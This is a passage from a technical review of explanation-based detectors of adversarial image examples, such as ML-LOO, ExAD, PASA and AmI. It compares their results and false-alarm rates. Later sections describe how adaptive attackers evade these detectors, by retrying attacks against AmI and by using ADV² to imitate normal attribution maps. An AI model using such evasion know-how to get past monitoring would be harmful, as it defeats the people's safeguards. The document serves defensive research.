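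Oksuz and colleagues found no type of explanation that is always unsafe. The risk depends on whether an explanation contains the particular numbers an attack needs, much as a detector's success depends on whether those numbers separate adversarial from normal inputs. Adding noise to an explanation may not remove the numbers an attacker needs. In one test, altering the explanations changed the accuracy of the attacker's copy of the model by only about half a percentage point.

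Unlike an explanation service, a detector can keep its explanation maps secret and return only a decision. This stops attackers from seeing the maps, but they can still estimate explanations from the model's predictions or compute them on a copy of the model. If the operator also shows users the maps that the detector examines, attackers can see which values they need to keep normal.

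## Why do adversarial inputs get unusual explanations?

An attack that barely changes an image can visibly change its attribution map, and researchers have proposed several reasons. One follows from arithmetic and holds for any model, but it is of little help in detecting attacks. The others depend on where an attack moves the input and which features it alters, and two of them make opposite predictions.

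### What completeness guarantees

Suppose that a method with completeness explains the same class c, with the same baseline, for a normal image x and its adversarial version x*. Let f_c be the model's score for the class and φᵢ the attribution score of feature i. Each map adds up to the image's class score minus the baseline's, so the baseline cancels when one total is subtracted from the other:

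Σ [φᵢ(x*) − φᵢ(x)] = f_c(x*) − f_c(x).

Some attribution scores rise and others fall, and these changes partly cancel. Without their signs, they add up to at least as much (the triangle inequality):

Σ |φᵢ(x*) − φᵢ(x)| ≥ |f_c(x*) − f_c(x)|.

If an attack lowers the score of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.1, the map for that class must change by at least 0.8 in total. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the average change per value may be 0.00026. Whether such a change stands out depends on the rest of the map. If the original map had positive scores totalling 10.9 and negative scores totalling −10, a change of 0.8 would be less than 4% of their combined absolute size.

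Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, applied the argument to two classes together, the correct class y and the attacker's target class t. They defined the discrepancy D as the average of the total changes in the two maps, and proved that any successful attack has

D ≥ ½ [f_y(x) − f_t(x)].

For example, a network might give a normal image a score of 5 for "dog" and 1 for "cat". For the network to choose "cat", the fall in the "dog" score and the rise in the "cat" score must total at least 4. Each score change forces a change of at least the same size in the map for its class, so the two maps change by at least 2 on average. This minimum depends only on the normal image, so a larger perturbation budget doesn't lower it.

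The comparison needs maps for both classes because the attacker can choose which score to change. If "cat" rises to just above 5 while "dog" stays at 5, the map for "dog" need not change. Boopathy and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found it easy to hide an attack from a comparison of maps because those studies compared the maps for only one class. Boopathy and colleagues also built an attack that fools the classifier while changing the maps as little as possible. On three image collections, a larger budget helped this attack roughly three times as much when it had to preserve one map as when it had to preserve two.

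The limit is also fairly close to the discrepancy seen in practice. For a small CIFAR-10 network, the median discrepancy was 4.36 and the median limit was 3.54.

### What a detector can't use

Without the original image, a detector can't measure this change, and it usually explains only the predicted class. Suppose the network gives the original image a score of 0.9 for "dog" and the attacked image a score of 0.9 for "cat", and the baseline scores 0 for both classes. Each map then sums to 0.9, so the lower bound on the difference between the maps is zero.

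Even with the original image, a change in the map would not be a sign of an attack, because any change in a class score forces a change in the map for that class. The same inequality holds between a photograph of a dog and an unrelated photograph of a cat. Boopathy and colleagues used the argument in training, where it is more useful because developers have the original image.

The bound also covers only methods with completeness, such as integrated gradients and class activation mapping. Leave-one-out lacks completeness, yet Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) found in *ML-LOO* that it detected adversarial examples better than the other attribution methods they tried. Something besides completeness must therefore make its maps of adversarial examples unusual.

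### Inputs close to a decision boundary

Yang and colleagues computed leave-one-out maps of the predicted class for CIFAR-10 images before and after a Carlini-Wagner attack. The scores were more spread out after the attack, as measured by their interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles). Most attacked images had a wider range than an arbitrary normal image, not just a wider range than their own originals, as a detector requires. Yang and colleagues conjecture that attacks tend to push inputs into an unstable region of the model's decision surface.

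They did not test this conjecture directly, but a simple calculation makes it plausible. In a model with two classes, the probability of the predicted class is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is its lead over the other class in raw score. Suppose that hiding one pixel reduces the lead by 0.5:

| Input | Lead | Probability before | Probability after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that barely succeeds | 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.426 | 0.124 |
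| Normal image | 4 | 0.982 | 0.971 | 0.011 |
| High-confidence attack | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.99993 | 0.00003 |

The usual Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that alters the classification, so the resulting image tends to be just past the decision boundary. A pixel in that image can have eleven times the effect that it has in the normal image, which spreads out the leave-one-out scores. However, a normal photograph that is hard to classify would also give the top class only a small lead and produce a spread-out map. The interquartile range may therefore be partly detecting low confidence rather than an attack.

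The table also shows how an attack can escape detection. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a setting that makes it continue until the wrong class leads by a chosen margin. Yang and colleagues report that the interquartile range of the output's map detects adversarial examples poorly when their confidence varies. They found that the network's middle layers still contained signs of uncertainty, and suggest this is because an attacked image's internal representation moves away from the original's gradually, layer by layer. Their full detector therefore also uses explanations of units inside the network.

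In *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019) offer a different reason. They concluded that a wrong decision rests on a relatively small number of features with high integrated-gradients scores. When they hid the highest-scoring pixels, normal images mostly kept their labels, while adversarial ones often did not. Their conclusion is easiest to believe for adversarial patches, the printable stickers that some attackers add to a scene, because the whole attack is in one place.

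For attacks that alter every pixel, the experiment's result doesn't require the evidence to be concentrated. Hiding the pixels that most favour a class lowers that class's score, and if its lead is small, the label will change even when the evidence is spread widely. Bhusal and colleagues observed the opposite pattern in integrated-gradients maps of ImageNet photographs, where positive scores covered more of the image after an attack. Both observations could be correct, since a map can have a few very high scores and many moderate ones.

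### Features that people don't notice

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to the data rather than to faults in the model. They call a feature useful if it tends to indicate the correct class, and robust if it still does so after an attacker has made the most damaging change allowed to the image. Wheels and windows are robust features of a car. Non-robust features predict the class well, but a tiny change to the image can add or remove them, and people generally can't make sense of them.

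The best evidence is an experiment that Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They altered every training image so that a network mistook it for a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, nearly all the labels look wrong. A new network trained on these images nevertheless classified 62.0% of normal test images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the target class.

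Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) used this theory in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* to explain unusual attribution maps. If an attack changes the non-robust features and leaves the robust ones mostly intact, the decision should depend on an abnormal mixture of the two. They computed SHAP values for the units in a network's second-to-last layer, producing a grid with a score for each unit and class. Normal car images had five distinctive rows in this grid, and normal cat images had a cluster of high scores elsewhere. When an attack made the network classify a car as a cat, two of the five rows remained and part of the cat cluster appeared.

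Fidel and colleagues suggest, in what they describe as speculation, that the two surviving rows correspond to robust car features and the three missing ones to non-robust features. They did not measure whether any of the units was robust. Their stronger evidence is a two-dimensional projection of the SHAP values for many CIFAR-10 images. Normal images formed ten clusters, one for each class, and adversarial images formed an eleventh. The separate cluster shows that the maps of attacked images were unusual for their new labels, but not that non-robust features were the reason.

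The division into two kinds of feature may also be too simple. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a single unit could respond to both kinds, and its SHAP value would not show which kind had influenced the decision. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as ordinary ones, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

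### Inputs that hardly react to noise

If adversarial inputs lie in unstable regions, random noise should affect them more than it affects normal inputs. Bhusal and colleagues tested this by adding noise to images and measuring the change in the network's raw class scores and in its integrated-gradients map. The noise affected adversarial images more on MNIST digits, but on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, both measures changed less for adversarial images than for normal ones. On CIFAR-10, the raw scores changed least for attacks with the largest budgets.

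Their explanation is that normal photographs tend to lie close to decision boundaries, so noise easily changes the network's output. Attacks move photographs outside the region covered by the training data, and the output varies little there. In a two-dimensional projection of the networks' internal features, attacked digits overlapped with normal ones, while attacked CIFAR-10 images lay mostly outside the region of normal images.

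The contrast between digits and photographs is hard to interpret because the noise also differed. Bhusal and colleagues chose the noise level that gave the best detection on each dataset, which was 0.5% of the range of pixel values for MNIST and 15% for CIFAR-10. Some of the reversal may come from the stronger noise used on CIFAR-10 rather than from the complexity of the images.

They also argue that the map must change with the scores. For a single-layer network, they derive that noise changes the map roughly in proportion to the change in the score, though the factor also depends on the particular noise. Under the completeness bound, which is weaker but holds for any network, the total change in the map for a fixed class is at least the change in the score. A detector can use this bound because it makes the noisy copy itself and so has both images. But the bound applies equally to normal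 and adversarial images, so it can't explain why one kind reacts less.

### Where both accounts can be true

The instability and noise accounts are compatible if they describe different adversarial examples. Crawford and colleagues separated two kinds by testing whether an attack on one CIFAR-10 network also changed the output of four others, trained in the same way from different random starting points. If it did, the attack had probably altered features that all the networks use. Otherwise, they called the adversarial example a bug, meaning a blind spot of one particular network.

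They then applied small random crops, rotations, flips and colour changes to both kinds. Ordinary PGD examples with a budget of 16/255 kept the attacker's label 95% of the time, while examples designed not to fool the other networks went back to the original label 86% of the time. The loss surface also dipped much more sharply around these bugs than around examples that used shared features, where it was about as smooth as around normal images.

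The budget affects which kind of adversarial example an attack finds. Crawford and colleagues scored each successful attack by how much it changed the other networks' output, where 1 is the typical difference between normal images of the two classes. The share of attacks scoring below 0.1 was 40% at a budget of 3/255, 15% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Instability therefore describes many small attacks well, but Bhusal and colleagues mostly tested larger ones, with budgets from 8/255 to 64/255. Consistent with this, their detector did little better than guessing against an L2 attack whose changes were about a sixth as large as those of their weakest L-infinity attack.

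Shared features explain why a strong attack can be as stable as a normal image, but not why it would be more stable. High confidence may explain the extra stability. PGD keeps increasing the error after the label changes, so the wrong class can end up with a larger lead than the correct class has on a normal image. A disturbance then barely changes the probability, as in the last row of the earlier table. Confidence can't be the whole explanation, because Bhusal and colleagues measured raw scores, and in the table the raw lead falls by 0.5 in every row. The network must also respond less to noise around these inputs, as they propose.

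One of their results fits the instability account less well. Their detector was highly accurate on a CIFAR-10 network against a Carlini-Wagner attack that did not require the wrong class to win by any extra margin, so the adversarial inputs should have been near the decision boundary. However, the attack could change each value by up to 0.15, so it may not have produced the very small changes that the account assumes.

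If weak attacks react to noise more than normal images do and strong attacks react less, some attacks of medium strength should react about as much as normal images. A detector that relied only on the size of the reaction would miss them.

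## How well do detectors built on explanations work?

In some tests, explanation-based detectors have caught nearly every adversarial image made by an attacker who didn't know about them. They do much worse against small perturbations and unfamiliar attacks, and at the low false-positive rates that a working system needs. The main designs date from 2019 to 2024.

### Detectors that learn from attacks

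Yang and colleagues began with a threshold on the interquartile range of a leave-one-out map. Their full detector, ML-LOO, also makes maps for units inside the network:

φᵢ = u(x) − u(x₋ᵢ),

where u is the activation of an internal unit and x₋ᵢ is the image with value i hidden. These maps need no extra runs of the network, because each run already produces the internal activations. The interquartile ranges of different units are on different scales, so a logistic regression combines them into one suspicion score. Yang and colleagues trained it on 1,000 adversarial images and their originals, then tested it on another 1,000 pairs.

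On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, ML-LOO had an AUC between 0.981 and 0.999 against six attacks, including FGSM, PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and one that uses only the model's decisions. LID, a detector that uses distances between internal activations instead of explanations, had a slightly lower AUC, between 0.970 and 0.990. The gap was wider at a false-positive rate of 1%, where ML-LOO detected 86% of Carlini-Wagner examples and LID detected 55%.

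Yang and colleagues also trained ML-LOO on Carlini-Wagner attacks with a random confidence margin for each image. Its AUC on similar attacks fell to 0.840, though no competing detector exceeded 0.65. Its AUC was 0.988 on high-confidence examples but only 0.711 on low-confidence ones. A version trained for the ordinary attack had scored 0.995 on what appears to be the same low-confidence attack. The low-confidence examples were therefore detectable, but the regression had learned weights that suited other attacks better.

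Fidel and colleagues trained a small neural network to detect adversarial images from the full grid of SHAP values instead of a summary of its spread. Each CIFAR-10 image has 640 values, one for each combination of 64 units and ten classes. The network learned from the grids of 19,463 normal images and 10,134 adversarial images made with many attacks and settings. Its AUC was 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST.

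*Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks* (Saito and Wang, 2019) showed that even simple classifiers can distinguish the explanation maps of attacked images from those of normal ones. Saito and Wang used a version of SHAP based on integrated gradients to explain an ImageNet classifier's predictions on 10,000 pairs of normal and attacked images. On the 20% of pairs held out for testing, a logistic regression was right about 99% of the time and a random forest about 99.8%. However, they tried only one attack, the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats small FGSM steps, and only one strength setting.

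In that experiment, normal images had larger absolute scores than attacked ones, whereas Yang and colleagues found a wider spread of scores after an attack. Both results are plausible because the studies used different explanations and attacks. A trained classifier can learn whichever pattern its examples contain, but someone setting a fixed threshold has to assume one of the two patterns.

### Several explanations at once

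*ExAD* (Vardhan, Liu et al., 2021) combines five explanation methods: LRP, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, gradient times input and pattern attribution, a refinement of LRP. It uses one small detector for each method and class, so ten classes need 50 detectors. If the network classifies an image as "cat", each of the five "cat" detectors checks the map from its own method, and ExAD flags the image if any detector classifies its map as abnormal.

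ExAD has two versions. In ExAD-CNN, the detectors are neural networks trained on both normal and adversarial maps. In ExAD-AE, they are autoencoders, networks that compress a map and then reconstruct it. The autoencoders are trained only on normal maps, so they tend to reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly, and a map with a large reconstruction error is treated as abnormal. Vardhan and colleagues set each autoencoder's threshold so that it wrongly flagged at most 0.2% of normal maps in a validation set, which means five detectors together can flag at most 1% of those images.

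On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, both versions caught between 98% and 100% of the examples from each of six attacks. They wrongly flagged between 0.6% and 1.1% of normal test images. Three features of the test make these results less impressive than they look:

- Each attack contributed only about 100 images per data set. Even 100 detections out of 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 97%.
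- Two of the six attacks had a budget of 0.3, nearly ten times the typical 8/255. A change of that size is easily visible in a colour photograph.
- Every attack aimed for the next class in the data set's list. On CIFAR-10, for example, all the false "cats" had started as birds, so the "cat" detectors never had to recognise an altered dog or lorry.

X-Ensemble is a similar design. According to Bhusal and colleagues, it also combines explanation methods and needs adversarial examples for training.

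### Masking the most important pixels

Jha and colleagues avoided training a detector altogether. Their method blacks out the pixels with the highest integrated-gradients scores and treats a changed label as a sign of an attack. On ImageNet photographs, masking the top 0.4% had these effects:

| Images | Share whose label changed |
|---|---|
| Normal | 33% |
| PGD | 71% |
| FGSM, three budgets | 71–76% |
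| DeepFool, which seeks a very small L2 change | 95% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 97% |
| Three types of adversarial patch | 98–99.7% |

The method is very good at detecting patches, but at this setting it would also flag a third of normal photographs. Masking only 0.1% of the pixels still changed the labels of 18% of normal images. The results on MNIST were worse. Masking the top 20% of pixels changed the labels of 53% to 72% of attacked digits, depending on the attack, and 19% of normal ones. The Carlini-Wagner attack was the hardest to detect on MNIST, although it was the easiest non-patch attack to detect on ImageNet. Masking may still be useful for choosing which images to examine more closely, or in a system that expects patches and can tolerate many false alarms.

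### PASA

Bhusal and colleagues' detector, PASA, adds random noise to an input and measures two changes:

δ₁ = ‖Z(x + noise) − Z(x)‖₁ and δ₂ = ‖φ(x + noise) − φ(x)‖₁.

Z is the list of raw class scores, φ is the integrated-gradients map, and the double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute changes. PASA learns what is normal from 5,000 unaltered training images, then sets a threshold for each measure to give a chosen false-positive rate, such as 1%, on other normal images.

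The design of Bhusal and colleagues' detector uses some knowledge of attacks, although they call it unsupervised. They chose the amount of noise by testing different levels on a set that included adversarial images. Noise also changes attacked digits more than normal ones, but changes attacked colour photographs less than normal ones, so a designer with only normal images would not know whether a large or small change indicates an attack.

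The paper also gives two incompatible rules for the final decision. Under one, PASA flags an input if either measure is abnormal, and under the other, only if both are. If each measure alone wrongly flags 1% of normal inputs, the first rule wrongly flags between 1% and 2% of them, and the second at most 1%.

Bhusal and colleagues compared PASA with other detectors that don't train on attacks. MagNet flags images that its autoencoder reconstructs badly, and Feature Squeezing compares the model's output for an image with its output for a simplified copy. The average AUCs over 14 attack settings were:

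| Data and network | PASA | MagNet | Spread of integrated-gradients scores | Feature Squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

PASA had the best average on every colour data set, though on the CIFAR-10 VGG network it beat MagNet by only 0.01. On MNIST it was the weakest of these four detectors, and it did little better than guessing against the Carlini-Wagner attack (0.58).

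An AUC well below 0.5 means that a detector found a difference but scored it in the wrong direction. Against PGD on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, Feature Squeezing had AUCs between 0.13 and 0.25, so it usually gave attacked images lower suspicion scores than normal ones. Reversing its scores would have raised those AUCs to between 0.75 and 0.87, but it would also have lowered its AUC against FGSM from above 0.75 to below 0.25. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect therefore can't know whether to reverse the scores.

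The averages also give a lot of weight to strong attacks. Only three of the 14 settings used a budget of 8/255, while eight used 32/255 or more, at least an eighth of the whole range. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, PASA's AUC at 8/255 was between 0.75 and 0.87, compared with its average of 0.93.

Bhusal and colleagues also tested PASA on records of network traffic, where an attacker tries to make an intrusion look harmless. The model being attacked was a small neural network that separated attacks from normal traffic with 99% accuracy. PASA's AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 for five methods of creating adversarial examples, while a threshold on the spread of attribution scores reached only 0.63 to 0.76. However, the adversarial examples were made by altering numbers that describe things such as a connection. Bhusal and colleagues acknowledge that real traffic might not be able to produce the altered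 numbers, so the test doesn't show how well PASA would catch a working intrusion.

### Unfamiliar attacks

A detector trained on known attacks can fail when an attacker uses another one. Yang and colleagues trained ML-LOO only on Carlini-Wagner examples and tested it on other attacks against the same CIFAR-10 ResNet. Its AUC stayed above 0.99 for DeepFool and the decision-only attack, which, like Carlini-Wagner, look for small L2 changes. For FGSM, it fell from 0.997 to 0.796. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 4% of FGSM examples, compared with 82% when it had been trained on them.

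Fidel and colleagues found almost no such loss. They repeatedly left one combination of attack and norm out of the training data and tested the detector on it. The overall AUC was 0.965 on CIFAR-10 and 0.973 on MNIST, about the same as for known attacks. This was an easier test than Yang and colleagues' because the training data contained many other attacks and could include the same algorithm with a different norm.

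After training on a single attack, the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner, ExAD-CNN detected between 86% and 100% of examples from the other five attacks. The lowest rate was for a momentum-based version of BIM on Fashion-MNIST, although that attack used a very large perturbation budget of 0.3.

A detector trained only on normal inputs needs no examples of attacks, but it can still work much better against some attacks than others. BIM and PGD are nearly the same algorithm. In PASA's tests, BIM took 10 steps, while PGD took 40 and began from a random point near the original image. With the same budget of 8/255 on an ImageNet ResNet, PASA's AUC was 0.97 for PGD and 0.37 for BIM. The longer attack may have pushed images further from normal ones, making them easier for PASA to detect.

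PASA also did badly against an L2 version of PGD, with an AUC of 0.59, though no other detector in the comparison did better. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients may not pick up such small changes. They also don't expect PASA in its present form to work against adversarial patches. Jha and colleagues' masking method works well against those, so the two methods may complement each other.

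### Different studies, different results

The low scores in the table for the spread of integrated-gradients maps are weak evidence against Yang and colleagues' results. Bhusal and colleagues named this detector U-LOO, after "leave-one-out", and meant it as an unsupervised version of ML-LOO, but they computed its maps with integrated gradients and left out the internal units. Yang and colleagues had already reported that leave-one-out worked best of the attribution methods they tried. We can therefore infer little about leave-one-out maps, and even less about the full ML-LOO detector, from an average AUC of 0.51 on one CIFAR-10 network.

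An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics for Interpretability, Trustworthiness, and Usability* (Bhusal, Shin and colleagues, 2023), gives a possible reason for the low scores. It found that plain gradients had a different spread on adversarial images, while integrated gradients showed no statistically significant difference. A threshold on one measure of spread caught 93.5% of PGD examples on CIFAR-10, and 99.6% of the flagged images were adversarial. On MNIST, a different measure worked better.

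Vardhan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about plain gradients. They considered six explanation methods for ExAD and dropped plain gradients because the results on their validation images were unacceptable, while integrated gradients did well. ExAD's detectors examine where the high scores lie in the map, whereas the other study's measure of spread ignores their positions. The best explanation method for detection may therefore depend on how the detector uses the map.

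Results for the same detector also vary. Vardhan and colleagues found that Feature Squeezing caught 52% of BIM examples on CIFAR-10, with about 5% false positives. In Bhusal and colleagues' tests, with a slightly smaller budget and a similar false-positive rate, it caught 19% on one network and 0.6% on another. If results for a well-known method can vary this much, a new detector outperforming others in the paper that introduces it is weak evidence that it will do so elsewhere.

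### False alarms

A high AUC can hide a detector's failure at the thresholds an operator would use:

| Detector and network | Attack | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-LOO, CIFAR-10 ResNet | Carlini-Wagner | 0.995 | 86% |
| ML-LOO, CIFAR-100 ResNet | Carlini-Wagner | 0.967 | 33% |
| ML-LOO, CIFAR-100 DenseNet | Carlini-Wagner | 0.958 | 7% |
| PASA, CIFAR-10 ResNet | Carlini-Wagner | 0.98 | 82.2% |
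| PASA, CIFAR-10 ResNet | FGSM, 8/255 | 0.87 | 22.6% |
| PASA, CIFAR-10 ResNet | PGD, 8/255 | 0.83 | 12.8% |
| PASA, CIFAR-10 ResNet | BIM, 8/255 | 0.75 | 3.2% |
| PASA, CIFAR-10 VGG | Carlini-Wagner | 0.82 | 6.8% |

In the third row, the detector catches only 7% of the adversarial images at a 1% false positive rate, because a few normal images have very high scores. At a 10% rate, it catches 88%.

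Even with PASA's 82.2% detection rate, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare. Suppose that one input in 10,000 is adversarial. Among a million inputs, PASA would flag about 82 of the 100 attacks and 1% of the 999,900 normal inputs, or 9,999. Only 82 of about 10,081 alarms, or 0.8%, would be real. If one input in 100 were adversarial, about 45% of the alarms would be real.

If one input in 10,000 is an attack, half of the alarms would be real only if the false-positive rate fell to about 0.008%, or one normal input in 12,000, with no loss of detection. The published tests are too small to measure such a rate. Yang and colleagues used 1,000 normal test images for each comparison, so their threshold for a 1% false-positive rate depends on the ten that looked most suspicious. Bhusal and colleagues also drew samples of 1,000, though they repeated the test ten times.

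False alarms may also be more common in practice than in these tests. Bhusal and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used only normal images that the network classified correctly, and Vardhan and colleagues counted false positives only among such images. Real inputs include blurred, unusual and ambiguous images that the network gets wrong, and a detector that reacts to low confidence would probably flag many of them. Those alarms would not be caused by attacks, though they may be useful to an operator who wants to catch all kinds of mistakes.

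How much a 1% false alarm rate matters depends on what happens after an alarm. A website's operators may accept asking 1% of users to upload a photograph again. At the same rate, a driving system that checks 30 camera images a second would get about 18 false alarms a minute, far too many for the car to stop each time.

### How much do the explanations add?

Most of the success of a detector that uses explanations might come from other information. Bhusal and colleagues separately tested the two measures PASA combines, the change in the attribution map and the change in the raw class scores. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the map measure alone worked almost as well as the full detector. On the CIFAR-10 VGG network, the score measure worked better than the map measure, and on CIFAR-100 the two were about equal. The combination was much better than either measure alone only on ImageNet. The map adds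 useful information in some cases, but a defender could sometimes get similar results from the class scores without computing any explanation.

Detectors that don't compute explanations are also faster. MagNet took less than 1 millisecond per image and Feature Squeezing about 9, while PASA, which uses explanations, took about 16. ExAD has to compute five explanations for every input.

More recent work has detected attacks without using the model. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes each image by 51 numbers, such as the amount of fine detail and the strength and direction of its edges. A small classifier then decides whether the image is adversarial. It classified 97.8% to 99.75% of images correctly when the training and test data came from the same kind of attack, and 86.17% to 99.6% when they came from different kinds. FeatureLens needs adversarial examples for training,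 as ML-LOO does, but it can protect a model whose parameters the defender doesn't have. Its results suggest that some attacks leave traces in the image that are easy to detect directly. A test that uses only such attacks can't show whether a detector needs explanations, because simple image statistics might catch the same examples.

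## Do the detectors hold against an attacker who knows them?

Most of the detection rates so far come from attacks aimed only at the classifier. An attacker who knows about a detector needs an input that fools the classifier and also gets past the detector, which a standard attack doesn't try to do. Suppose 1,000 altered versions of a photograph fool the classifier within the perturbation budget, and the detector flags 990 of them. If a standard attack produces one of the 1,000 at random, the detector's true-positive rate is 99%. An adaptive attack searches for one of the other ten, and if it usually finds one, the true-positive rate falls close to zero.

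*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten detection methods from seven papers. Many missed attacks even when the attacker ignored the detector, and all ten failed when the attacker designed the attack to evade them. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties these detectors relied on were not intrinsic to adversarial examples.

### The dispute over AmI

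In 2018, Tao, Ma and colleagues presented AmI ("Attacks meet Interpretability"), a detector for face recognition. They swapped features such as eyes and noses between photographs and recorded which neurons (internal units) responded. AmI runs a copy of the network with these neurons strengthened and others weakened. If the copy and the original identify different people, AmI flags the photograph, on the theory that a correct identification should depend on features that people recognise.

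*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) concludes that AmI is not robust. Carlini's attack changed each colour value by at most 0.01, about a third of the typical limit. AmI detected none of the resulting images, although it wrongly flagged 9.9% of normal ones. Tao and colleagues' paper had not specified what kind of attacker AmI should withstand, and Carlini learned of the 0.01 limit only through private correspondence.

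Carlini describes the attack as oblivious to the defence, because it used only the original network to make each image. But it also checked each image against AmI and tried again if AmI rejected it. The median number of attempts was 25. If every attempt had the same chance of success, AmI rejected about 97% of them. A detector can therefore catch nearly every attempt and still fail against a persistent attacker. An attacker with a private copy of AmI could make these attempts unnoticed, but one who had to use a live system would typically set off about two dozen alarms first.

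Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, tried to reproduce both papers' results. They focused on a parameter β that controls how much AmI strengthens the selected neurons. It multiplies a neuron's activation by

2.15 − e^(−q/β),

where q is the number of standard deviations by which the activation exceeds the minimum. For q = 3, the multiplier is 1.20 at the default β of 60 and 1.60 at a β of 5. At the default setting, Ma and colleagues got much lower detection rates than the original paper. They could match its results only by choosing β separately for different attacks:

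| Attack | Published detection rate | Rate at β = 60 | β that matched the published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first target | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, next target | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Spectacle frames, first target | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Spectacle frames, next target | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| BIM | 90% | 61% | 14 |

An operator can't tune a detector this way, because the attack would have to be known in advance.

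AmI caught all of Carlini's examples that it had missed at a β of 60 when β was lowered to 5. Ma and colleagues took this as evidence that AmI could still be effective. But they gave no false-positive rate for the new setting, and a detector can catch every attack simply by flagging every input. They also criticised Carlini for considering only missed attacks, although Carlini had reported the 9.9% false-positive rate. Most importantly, Carlini had selected these examples because they passed AmI at the old setting. An attacker facing a β of 5 would look for images that pass at 5, and Ma and colleagues did not test such an attack.

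*Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025), a follow-up by two of them, includes the missing counts. They used Carlini's code to generate 6,705 images. At a β of 5, AmI flagged all 1,320 images that fooled the original network, but it also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 that the network still recognised correctly, or 92%. At a β of 60, it flagged 10 of 4,251 correctly recognised images, or 0.2%. These images were failed attacks rather than ordinary photographs, so 92% is not a normal false-positive rate, but it suggests that AmI flags nearly everything at a β of 5.

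The comparison between the two settings is also weak. Only 13 images fooled the original network in the run with β at 60, compared with 1,320 in the run with β at 5. The original network doesn't depend on β, so the two runs can't have covered the same images. The direct evidence that the new setting fixes Carlini's attack is AmI's result on those 13 images, three of which it missed. The detection rate also varied with the operating system and software framework, from none of four adversarial images on one computer to two of four on another.

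Neither paper found a setting that catches Carlini's examples with an acceptable number of false alarms. But AmI's failure is only indirect evidence about other explanation-based detectors, because AmI selects its neurons once for the whole network instead of computing an attribution map for each input.

### Misleading the classifier and the explanation together

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, tested attribution maps directly with an explanation-preserving attack called ADV². It assumes full access to the classifier and to the explainer, the method that produces the map. They attacked four kinds of explainer:

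- plain gradients
- class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM
- MASK, which searches for a small region whose removal lowers the class score
- RTS, a separate network trained to predict the map directly

On ImageNet photographs, the attack made two classifiers choose the attacker's class 96% to 100% of the time, with an average confidence of at least 0.98. To compare the maps before and after the attack, Zhang and colleagues divided the area highlighted in both by the area highlighted in either. This overlap was above 0.5 for all four explainers and above 0.9 for RTS. On a competition-winning model for diagnosing skin lesions, it was above 0.62.

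A map that looks like the original could mislead a doctor, but a detector may check whether the map is normal for the new label. In an experiment more relevant to such a detector, Zhang and colleagues made the attack imitate an arbitrary map, such as a random rectangle or the map of a photograph from an unrelated class. The attack still produced the chosen wrong class 99% to 100% of the time. For CAM, the average difference from the chosen rectangle or circle was 0.04, compared with 0.50 from the original map. Plain gradients were harder to control, with differences of 0.10 and 0.16. An attacker could presumably use the same method to imitate a typical map for the new label.

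Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a prediction-interpretation gap, in which an explainer describes only part of the classifier's behaviour, so an attacker can control that part and the prediction separately. Plain gradients describe the slopes at one point, CAM describes the features in a late layer, and MASK describes the response to hidden regions. Once trained, RTS doesn't use the classifier. The completeness bound forces some change in an integrated-gradients map, but the required change may be too small to prevent an attack.

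If explainers describe different parts of the classifier's behaviour, an attack on one may fail to fool another. An attack on plain gradients left CAM maps about as far from the originals (0.24) as an ordinary PGD attack did (0.22). But an attack on CAM partly carried over to other explainers, reducing the difference in MASK maps from 0.28 to 0.18 and in RTS maps from 0.22 to 0.13. Zhang and colleagues suggested using several explainers together, but warned that an attacker could target them all and that explainers can disagree, which makes their maps hard to combine.

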